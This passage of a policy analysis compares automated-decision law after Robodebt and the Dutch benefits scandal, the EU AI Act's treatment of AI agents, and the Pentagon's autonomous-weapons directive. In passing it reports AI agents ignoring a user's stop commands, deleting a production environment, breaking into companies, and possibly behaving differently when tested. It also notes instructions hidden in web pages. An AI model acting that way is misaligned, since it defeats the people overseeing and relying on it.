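A false debt notice does the same harm whether a formula or a trained model produced it. The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) reflect this by proposing a legal framework for automation in government services, whatever the technique. People would have a plain explanation of the process and a clear way to seek a review, independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms, and a public body would have the power to audit the systems. The government responded by considering such a framework, according to iTnews'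 *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that EU law already protects people from automated decisions of every kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 22 doesn't depend on technique, so it would probably cover a debt that a Robodebt-style system raised without an official's involvement. An EU government could still authorise such debts by law, but only with safeguards.

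The Dutch model is a more difficult case because officials made the final decisions. In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else (case C-634/21). The German credit agency SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 because it hadn't refused the loan, and the lender might be unable to explain the score.

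Dutch officials did not see the risk score, so they can hardly have relied on it when they reclaimed a benefit. But the score largely determined whose payments were delayed. It is less clear whether a delay of several months is a significant enough effect for Article 22 to apply. The Dutch government asked for guidance on such selection tools, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens responded with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). The government was still answering parliamentary questions about these tools in 2025 (Tweede Kamer, 2025).

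Privacy law did have a documented effect on the Dutch model. In July 2020 managers permanently ended its use because it did not meet the GDPR's requirements. But staff had already stopped using it the previous November, after more than six years, when they were needed to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. A broad rule does little good if nobody enforces it. In Australia, the tribunal that rejected averaged debts was also applying a law that applied regardless of technique, and the government carried on anyway.

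Another defence of the narrow definition is that a law covering all software would be unworkable. Every payroll program and database would need a legal assessment, and some of the Act's duties, such as those on training data, make no sense for software that wasn't trained. This is a good reason not to put all software under the AI Act, but a weaker objection to a separate law on automated decisions, which could apply only when a system affects something important, such as a person's income or home. The AI Act's own duties already depend on what people use a system for, which is why, according to the guidelines, the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under it.

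The claim that the definition will leave another scheme like Robodebt outside the Act is a prediction, and so is the claim that the Act would have prevented much of the Dutch harm. The definition has applied only since February 2025, and Robodebt happened under another country's laws. In the Dutch case, the Act's duties might have exposed the citizenship indicator sooner, but they would not have made the childcare law less harsh. The documented record does show that a fixed rule can do as much damage to people on benefits as a learned score, or more.

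When a system can take away someone's income, the technique it uses is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to check it, though it is useful for deciding how. A few payslips from a casual worker would have exposed the fault in Robodebt's averaging. Analysts had to compare about 79,000 people with everyone else who received the benefits to find out whom the Dutch model selected too often.

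## How the EU AI Act ranks risk, and where agents fall

A spam filter and a model that decides whose benefits to check can both count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but only the second is likely to face strict duties. Once software meets the definition, the use intended by its provider, the company that puts it on the market, matters most, and its technique matters much less. A second set of rules covers the general-purpose models inside many systems, and there the first test is how much computation went into training. An AI agent can fall under both sets of rules, but the Act has no category for agents.

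### One track for uses and another for models

The Act sorts AI systems into four groups by their intended purpose:

- It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, with limited exceptions, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High-risk systems are either part of a product that needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or have a use that appears in Annex III. That list covers eight areas, including employment, education, public benefits, policing and critical infrastructure.
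- Some systems have only transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are talking to AI.
- The rest, including spam filters, have almost no duties.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documents, and build in logging and human oversight. The provider also has to show that the system is accurate, robust and secure before selling it.

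The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for public comment, treat the Annex III list as exhaustive. They call the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system is high-risk under that list. Putting a person in the loop doesn't change the classification. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, but adding an approval step isn't enough to qualify. The Dutch benefits scandal supports this approach, since the risk score did harm even though officials made the final decisions.

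The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one during negotiations, which were still going on when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Providers of these models must now document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce any large-scale risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

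The Act presumes that a model belongs in this higher class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each weight and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This model falls just below the threshold, while one with twice as many weights would be well above it, at 1.8 × 10²⁵. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold.

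The threshold is convenient because a provider can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but it is a crude measure of danger. An agent can improve a great deal while its model's training computation stays the same, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did. Training computation also doesn't reflect what a model has access to. A model just below the threshold could do more damage with a hospital's administrator password than a model far above it could do in a chat window.

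### Learning, self-modification and autonomy in the text

Suppose a hiring agent keeps notes on which applicants managers interviewed and treats each interview as a success. Managers mostly interview the people it ranked highly, so its notes strengthen its existing preferences. Article 15(4) covers feedback loops like this. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

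Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes the provider specified in the first assessment don't count as substantial, so the rule suits agents with memory as poorly as the FDA's change plans do. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents cannot currently comply with the Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

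That may be a reasonable result, since nobody should rely on an untraceable agent to reject job applicants. But both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they probably wouldn't cover the customer service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds.

The Act covers self-modification mostly in its rules for general-purpose AI models. Recital 110 lists models that copy themselves or train other models among the possible systemic risks. A recital creates no duties, but it helps to interpret the duty to assess and reduce such risks. An agent that edits its own scaffold is harder to classify. If the agent is high-risk, a large unplanned edit could be a substantial modification, and a person who substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. It is unclear who would become the provider if the agent made the edit.

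Autonomy and tools appear in Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission should consider when it decides whether to add a model to the systemic-risk class. Most of the criteria concern size, data and numbers of users, but point (e) includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. These factors can be decisive, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*

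This is probably the closest the Act comes to ranking by access, but it ranks the model as a whole rather than the accounts and permissions that a company gives a particular agent. The model's provider may never learn about those.

Neither track has a class for open-ended goals. The worry about such goals appears instead in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 on how model providers can meet their duties. The Code lists loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model, as a systemic risk. According to Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, providers following the Code should also consider long-term planning, evasion of human oversight, self-improvement and resistance to having goals changed. Carlsmith shares many of these concerns.

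Commitment 8 of the Code also requires providers to decide who oversees each systemic risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. These roles matter because some of the 2026 break-ins went unnoticed or undisclosed for months.

Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act would not cover a Patriot missile battery, whatever software it ran.

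### One agent in three jobs

A company could use the same agent, with the same model and scaffold, to summarise mail, screen job applicants and run its servers. The table assumes that the seller offers a separate version for each job. The worst outcomes in the table are rough judgements.

| | Summarising mail | Screening applicants | Running servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Not high-risk | High-risk | Usually not high-risk |
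| Main duties under the Act | Transparency, for example if it writes to people | The full set for high-risk systems | Transparency, if any |
| What it can act on | One mailbox, which it only reads | Applicants' chances of a job | Every file and service on the machines |
| Plausible worst outcome | Someone misses an important message | Thousands of people unfairly lose a chance of work | A long outage, lost data or an attack on outsiders |

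If the model is above the compute threshold, its provider has the same systemic-risk duties in all three cases, so the model track can't be used to distinguish between them.

Ranking the hiring agent above the mail agent makes sense because biased screening can harm applicants, who never chose to use the system and may not know why they were rejected. One added function can move a system from high-risk to prohibited. For example, the company would normally be breaking the law if it also used the hiring agent to judge applicants' emotions from video interviews.

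The mail agent's risk class is less convincing if its owner lets it delete messages and send replies. Sending replies might bring a transparency duty, but deleting mail would not make the agent high-risk. The agent that ignored Summer Yue's commands to stop had this kind of access. The Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk systems, but this would not apply to a product sold only to manage mail.

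Server agents show the clearest mismatch between an agent's legal duties and the harm it can do. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage. For coding and server agents, Nannini and colleagues list a transparency duty under the AI Act and possible duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. They don't list these agents as high-risk.

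An ordinary company's servers are usually not critical infrastructure. Even in a large cloud centre, AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives the example of a system controlling the fire alarms. Systems that optimise the network, predict its load or manage trouble tickets are outside the high-risk class. A system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid is also excluded because its link to any harm is indirect, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect the grid's stability.

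Recital 55 describes safety components of critical infrastructure as parts that the infrastructure does not need to function. A fire alarm fits that description, but an agent that keeps the servers running does not. Oddly, greater dependence on the agent could therefore weaken the case for calling it high-risk.

In practice, most companies will buy one general agent rather than three versions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the user decides what a tool like ChatGPT or Copilot does, and may therefore take on the provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use. But under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a seller presents its agent as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise.

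A seller can respond by treating the agent as high-risk or by clearly excluding hiring and the other listed uses everywhere. Excluding them will often be cheaper. An employer who screens applicants with the agent anyway could then become its provider, even though the employer didn't build it and may not know how to test it. The provider's duties would then fall on a company less able to carry them out than the seller, partly because Article 25(2) doesn't require a seller that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses to hand over its documentation.

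### Whether agents need rules of their own

The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient. An agent usually contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Nannini and colleagues largely agree. They think lawmakers deliberately left agents undefined, which spares them from rewriting the Act whenever the technology changes. They think a provider should begin by listing everything its agent does, which systems it connects to and whom it affects.

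The draft guidelines of May 2026 apply this approach to agents. If several linked AI components together serve a high-risk purpose, the provider must treat them as one system. A seller therefore can't split its hiring agent into a CV reader, a scorer and an email writer and claim that each does only a preparatory task. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* reports that guidance on the transparency rules also includes agents among its examples. The Commission still calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary" and has asked for bids to help it evaluate the safety and security of agents.

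Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the Act covers agents in principle but argue that its requirements fit them badly:

- Accuracy assumes there is a right answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and people can reasonably disagree about the result.
- The security rules for systems name attacks such as corrupted training data, but not instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads.
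- The privacy rules assume that a provider collects its data before release, while an agent continues to collect it.
- Private employers are exempt from the Act's assessment of effects on fundamental rights, which in any case happens only periodically.
- A stop button assumes there is a safe state to stop in, but an agent may already have placed an order that nobody can cancel.

Most of these are measurement problems, and the technical standards still being written could solve some of them. Testers can't mark a housing decision right or wrong, but they can check whether the agent treats similar families alike. It's true that a stop button can't recall a payment, but it can prevent the next one.

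A more basic problem is that these requirements apply mainly to high-risk systems. Even excellent standards for accuracy and oversight would do little about the server agent, because its provider wouldn't have to follow them. Gardhouse and Oueslati come closer to identifying this problem when they point out that only model providers must address the risk of misuse, for example in cyberattacks, while agent providers face only general security requirements.

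Faroldi goes further and argues that the method itself fails. Product safety law relies on a stable purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose probability someone can estimate. A coffee machine has all three, but a general agent has none, because its value lies in doing whatever the user needs and it can combine harmless steps in ways nobody expected. A purpose such as "helping users" is too broad to guide a risk assessment, and anything narrower would misdescribe the product.

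He thinks the Code of Practice identifies the dangers of agents but relies on the wrong remedies, such as filtering a model's inputs and outputs. An agent can do harm through a long series of actions that each look innocent. He also objects that the Act relies mostly on assessment before release. That objection became slightly weaker in July 2026, when the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, explained to the Code's signatories how they could study their models' behaviour in use as part of their monitoring, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

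For agents in restricted settings, Faroldi proposes measuring the chance that they break specified rules. For a coding agent on an isolated machine, testers might give each forbidden act *i* a weight *w*ᵢ for its seriousness and estimate the probability *p*ᵢ that the agent does it during a task:

risk = *p*₁*w*₁ + *p*₂*w*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*w*ₙ

In an invented example, contacting the internet has a weight of 10 and happens in one run in a thousand, so it adds 0.01 to the total. This is the familiar product of likelihood and severity, but it covers the agent's whole series of actions rather than each output. Regulators could start using such a measure soon. The hard part is finding rare violations, since the agent may behave differently in a test.

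For general agents, Faroldi wants designs that make an agent treat legal norms as reasons for acting, as people can. This is a much less secure basis for regulation because, as he admits, nobody can reliably tell from behaviour alone whether an agent has accepted a norm or is only complying with it. Until someone can, a regulator would do better to limit what the agent can reach.

### What applies now and what has to wait

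The duties for the hiring agent were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them shortly before that date. The main parts of the Act now have this timetable:

- The original prohibitions have applied since February 2025.
- Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.
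- Most transparency duties have applied since August 2026.
- Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months late.
- Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year late.

The official reasons for the delay were missing standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the timetable that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

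The Omnibus also clarified that a system meant only for automation, convenience or better performance does not have a safety function. A component can still qualify as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety or property, so a server agent could arguably belong in the class.

A system on the market before the cut-off date is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change so often that most will probably lose this exemption quickly. A scoring model could keep it for years if its maker never updates it. That gives makers a reason not to update, which is unfortunate given how much better the updated sepsis alarm was than the 2018 version.

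Enforcement against the largest models began in August. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The Office prefers to talk to companies first and use its formal powers if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

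The Omnibus also made the Office responsible for supervising more AI systems. With some exceptions, the Office supervises an agent if the same corporate group makes both the agent and the model inside it. If a start-up builds a nearly identical agent on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises it. This division may be practical, but it isn't based on how dangerous the agents are.

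### Wrong priorities or a different aim

Critics can fairly say that lawmakers put more effort into high-risk systems than into general-purpose models. The chapter on high-risk systems runs from Article 6 to Article 49, while the chapter on general-purpose models covers only Articles 51 to 56. As a result, the Act can place fewer requirements on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a program that ranks CVs.

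But the length of a chapter is a poor measure of priorities, and the timetable suggests the opposite ones. The rules for the most capable models already apply. The delay affects people who lose a job or a benefit because of a high-risk system, who must wait until December 2027 for the protection the Act promised them.

The Act also has a different aim from a ranking of AI threats. Article 1 commits it to a working internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Intended purpose is a sensible way to sort most systems for those aims. A company can state it before selling a product, an inspector can check it against the advertising, and it shows who might be harmed. The Dutch risk score helped to hurt thousands of families, but a law that ranked systems only by their worst possible outcome might have left it out because it could never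 have caused a global catastrophe.

This defence is incomplete, because when lawmakers added systemic risk, they took on some responsibility for large-scale harm from capable models but attached the duties to the model instead of to what an agent can access. Cybersecurity and liability laws fill part of that gap. A requirement to limit permissions, keep logs and test the stop button would fill more of it, and would make sense for any agent with extensive access, whatever its purpose.

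The Commission could add some uses of agents to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, without a new law or a legal definition of an agent. Article 7 lets it add uses within the eight existing areas. The criteria include how autonomously a system acts, how many people it could harm and how easily the result could be reversed. All three would favour listing an agent with administrator rights over a major cloud centre. The Commission would still have to show a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as serious as those already on the list, so an outage that cost only money would probably not be enough.

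## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the myths about it

The EU AI Act leaves out military systems. In the United States, the main policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It was the first policy of its kind in any country when the Pentagon issued it in November 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update in June 2026. Many people, including senior officers, have wrongly believed that the directive bans autonomous weapons or requires a person to approve every shot.

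### What counts as selecting a target

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised directive, sorts weapons by what is left for an operator to decide after switching them on:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but an operator is able to step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
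- A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon can still find and track possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire and steer itself to the target. Even a "fire and forget" missile that searches for its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous, if the crew follows procedures that make it likely the missile will detect only the targets they selected.

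A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a certain model of tank. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer sees four tanks on a road and sends it to destroy them, but autonomous if the officer sends it to destroy any tank of that model in the next valley. The 2012 directive used the term "specific target group" without defining it. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that directive, calls the new definition the most significant clarification in the revision in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*.

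The definition still leaves some hard cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent after a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether an operator still counts as having selected them.

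Another difficulty is that the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they *can* do and semi-autonomous ones by what people *intend* them to do. The Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril, seems to fit both definitions because it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator has to approve each attack. The rules on reviews mostly resolve this overlap, since they depend on whether the weapon has a mode in which people intend it to act autonomously. Commanders may not later switch a weapon to autonomous use without the required approval.

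### A gun, a drone, a missile and an advisory tool

None of these definitions mentions machine learning. The table applies them to four systems and covers two different uses of the missile. The classifications are interpretations of the text, since the Pentagon has not published rulings on these cases.

| System | Technique | Who selects the target | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
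| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Conventional software | The gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, when it defends a crewed ship |
| Harpy drone | A stored library of radar signals | The drone | Autonomous | Yes, if the Pentagon developed one |
| Missile with a learned seeker, fired at aircraft the operator chose | Trained image model | The operator | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same missile, sent to find any bomber of a certain type | Trained image model | The missile | Autonomous | Yes |
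| AI tool that proposes targets | Often a trained model | The operator | Semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon, otherwise outside the directive | No |

The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025), a person normally controls it directly. If more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode in which the gun engages them by itself. The Navy has recently used it in the Red Sea against missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen.

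The Harpy is an Israeli drone from the early 1990s. In autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then flies into the source. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen uses the Harpy as an example of an autonomous weapon that needs no machine learning.

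Horowitz gives the example of a missile that uses computer vision to find its target. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz compares it to the radar-guided missiles that pilots already use and says the main difference is a smarter seeker. The missile's class depends on the order it is given, so the same model weights can be in a semi-autonomous weapon under one order and an autonomous weapon under another.

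A tool that proposes targets can strongly influence who dies, but the directive treats pointing out targets as a semi-autonomous function as long as an operator decides. If the tool is separate software at a headquarters, it may not be part of a weapon system. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan operations and offer commanders options.

### Two reviews and several ways around them

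An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, when it leaves the experimental stage, and again before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

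The officials verify seven points before development and another seven before fielding. The first list includes whether the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and takes account of risks to anyone who isn't a target. The second includes the operators' training, tests under realistic conditions and a legal review. One point on each list applies only to weapons with AI capabilities. Under the directive, therefore, whether a weapon uses AI affects what officials check, but not which weapons they check.

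The policy also requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that has no limits on time and area. This rule probably does more than any other to contain the worst outcome, because it restricts what a faulty weapon can reach, whatever caused the fault.

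Four groups of weapons don't need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming

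The group of weapons that defends bases and ships includes the Patriot, whose software misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles in 2003. An exemption for weapons that target equipment doesn't keep people safe if the weapon misidentifies its target or if there are people inside the equipment.

The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. Before, a supervised defensive weapon had to be at the base or on the ship it protected, where someone could switch it off by hand. Now it can be elsewhere on a network. The revision also added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and this one doesn't require the attack to be sudden or overwhelming. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn points out that almost any shot by a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it. A robot dog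 carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without a senior review and fight a tank formation it met, even though tanks usually have crews.

Exempt weapons must still go through the directive's ordinary testing. The directive doesn't apply at all to cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed vehicles, unguided or manually guided munitions, or anything that isn't a weapon system. Some of these exclusions are odd for a policy about who selects the target, because nobody selects the person who steps on a mine, and the AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 chose some of their targets themselves. Other rules may cover these cases, but the directive gives no reason for excluding them.

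The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together, and it did not let the waiver cover the legal review. Since 2023, any one of the officials can apparently request a waiver, and the directive no longer excludes the legal review. Another paragraph of the directive still requires legal reviews whenever the military buys or modifies such weapons, so dropping the exclusion may matter less than it seems to.

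### Officers who thought the policy required a human in the loop

In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who was responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's office for defence against small drones, said that under existing policy "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Allen replies that Pelini was wrong, because neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy requires a human in the loop.

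Allen's other example is less clear. In April 2021, General Mike Murray, who then led Army Futures Command, said a human had to take part in any decision to use lethal force against another human. But he described this as his own limit, which he thought was "well within our current policies". He may have meant only that policy allowed him to set it. Breaking Defense then reported the requirement as official policy.

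People outside the Pentagon also made the opposite mistake. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, called the 2012 directive the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Some observers thought the Pentagon was just waiting for the directive to expire, although every Pentagon directive comes up for renewal after ten years. Inside the department, some leaders treated the review as a barrier to autonomous systems.

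Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive, found in 2025 that three myths had survived the revision. They were that the policy bans some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the tactical loop, and that it regulates research, prototypes and experiments. He considers the second the most harmful and would prefer to stop talking about loops. A pilot who fires an ordinary guided missile doesn't supervise it all the way to the target either. What the directive requires is an informed human decision before the use of force, for which someone remains accountable. (Nuclear weapons are an exception. A separate 2022 policy does promise a human in the loop for decisions about using them.)

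The directive's wording makes some of this confusion understandable. Its opening paragraphs apply it to the "design, development, acquisition, testing" and use of weapons, which sounds as if it covers experiments. It becomes clear only later that the senior reviews begin at formal development. The 2012 version also barred armed drones with semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. Someone who remembered that clause might easily have thought it applied to every weapon. The 2023 version omits it, though a drone that chose new targets on its own would count as autonomous anyway.

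### Whether the myths held anything back

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The review is central to the policy, but after more than six years it had apparently never been used. Allen takes the fact that no one had tried to pass the review as proof of how demanding it is.

The same fact has other possible explanations. The military may not have wanted a weapon that needed review, because semi-autonomous and exempt systems met its needs. It may have granted waivers, as Breaking Defense suggests. Or the most advanced projects may still have been experiments, which need no review. We can't tell from the 2019 statement whether one of these explanations is right or whether a myth discouraged people from applying.

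Pelini's remark is better evidence because he was an officer who helped decide what counter-drone weapons should do, and he believed the policy prohibited something it allowed without senior review. The directive already exempted supervised weapons from that review if they defended bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks, and a weapon that shoots down small drones can meet those conditions. His mistaken belief probably affected what his office asked for, but Allen doesn't name a weapon that the office delayed, cancelled or made less autonomous because of it.

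Horowitz goes further and claims that the myths are holding back the department's use of autonomy. He was in a good position to know, but he doesn't name a delayed programme either. The Phalanx and the Patriot have kept their automatic modes, so the myths haven't stopped the military from using the defensive systems it already had.

More recent complaints about slow drone defence don't settle the question. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports on a November memo in which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that "self-imposed restrictions" would no longer delay protection against drones. He told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memo is good evidence that approvals were slow, but Vincent blames lengthy procedures for buying and fielding the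 equipment, and mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor a human in the loop.

It is plausible but unproven that myths about the directive slowed defensive weapons that it permits. A single document showing that an office dropped an automatic mode because of the directive would be much stronger evidence than anything published so far.

### When a retrained weapon needs another review

In 2022, Allen saw a more practical problem, which was that the 2012 directive didn't explain whether each retrained version of a weapon had to go back to the senior officials. A learned seeker may need retraining whenever the enemy repaints its aircraft or the weather changes. The directive only required tests of any change, to make sure that critical safety features still worked. Allen feared that if every retraining also needed two senior reviews, an already high barrier might become impossible to overcome.

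He proposed that the officials approve the process for making changes instead. They would examine how the developers gather new training data and test each update, and would list in advance which new features require another review. The FDA's change plans for medical devices work much the same way.

The 2023 directive goes part of the way. A previously approved autonomous weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. Suppose the officials have approved a missile that finds one type of bomber over the sea:

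- If developers retrain the seeker on more pictures of the same bomber, they have to test the new version but probably don't need another senior review.
- If they retrain it to find a second type of aircraft, they change its targets and probably do.
- If commanders want to use the missile over cities, they may need a new review even though nobody has changed the software.

The rule about environments guards against the problem Epic's sepsis alarm had when it moved between hospitals. As in the FDA's example, the comparison is with the version officials approved, not the latest update.

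The directive also treats the ability to retrain as a safety feature. Before a weapon is fielded, its developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The military must then monitor for changes in the weapon, its data or its surroundings that call for more tests.

But the directive doesn't define "substantially" or require a plan like the FDA's, with fixed pass marks. The officials could write such a plan into an approval, since a change counts as new only if it falls outside what they approved, but it's unknown whether they would. A weapon that updated its own weights during a mission would fit the rules badly, because the directive requires tests after every change and nobody could run them in time.

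Allen made three other requests. He asked for a clearer account of what makes a weapon autonomous, and the definition of a specific target group helps with that. He also wanted it to be clearer which weapons need the senior reviews. A new flow chart shows this, and a new working group advises offices that are unsure. Finally, he wanted the Pentagon to define an "AI-enabled" system and explain how that status affects the review. The 2023 version adds requirements for systems with AI capabilities but doesn't define those systems, so an office could still be unsure whether the requirements apply to a weapon with a slightly smarter sensor.

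### Critics who want prohibitions

Human Rights Watch, writing with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that the policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, while Horowitz worries that people think it does. The two groups want to prohibit weapons that work without meaningful human control and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive allows both if they pass review or if the deputy secretary waives the review.

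The Pentagon rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the proposal to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Horowitz himself finds it much easier to imagine proving that an autonomous weapon can recognise ships or planes than proving that it can judge whether someone is a combatant. An honest review would probably reject such a weapon today, but a ban wouldn't depend on who conducts the review or how urgent a war seems.

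Human Rights Watch also points out that nobody has defined an "appropriate" level of human judgment. American diplomats have defended the vagueness by saying that the right level changes with the situation. This is true, since a gun firing at missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than a robot in a town. But without a definition, outsiders have no standard for judging a decision, and they rarely learn of the decisions anyway. In January 2023 an official refused to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through the review, though the Pentagon had answered that question four years earlier. In June 2026 the department was still "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

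Another complaint is that the directive applies only to the Defense Department, so it doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, or the police and border forces. The same drone could need two senior reviews in one agency and none in another, even though it would be just as likely to hit the wrong person.

Human Rights Watch's criticism of the new definition of "unintended engagement" is weaker than its others. The old definition referred to force that damaged unintended people or objects, while the new one refers to force used against them. The group worries that this leaves out indirect harm, such as damage to infrastructure that civilians need. But the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, and an official told the group that the change was meant to broaden the definition.

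### A test that doesn't depend on technique

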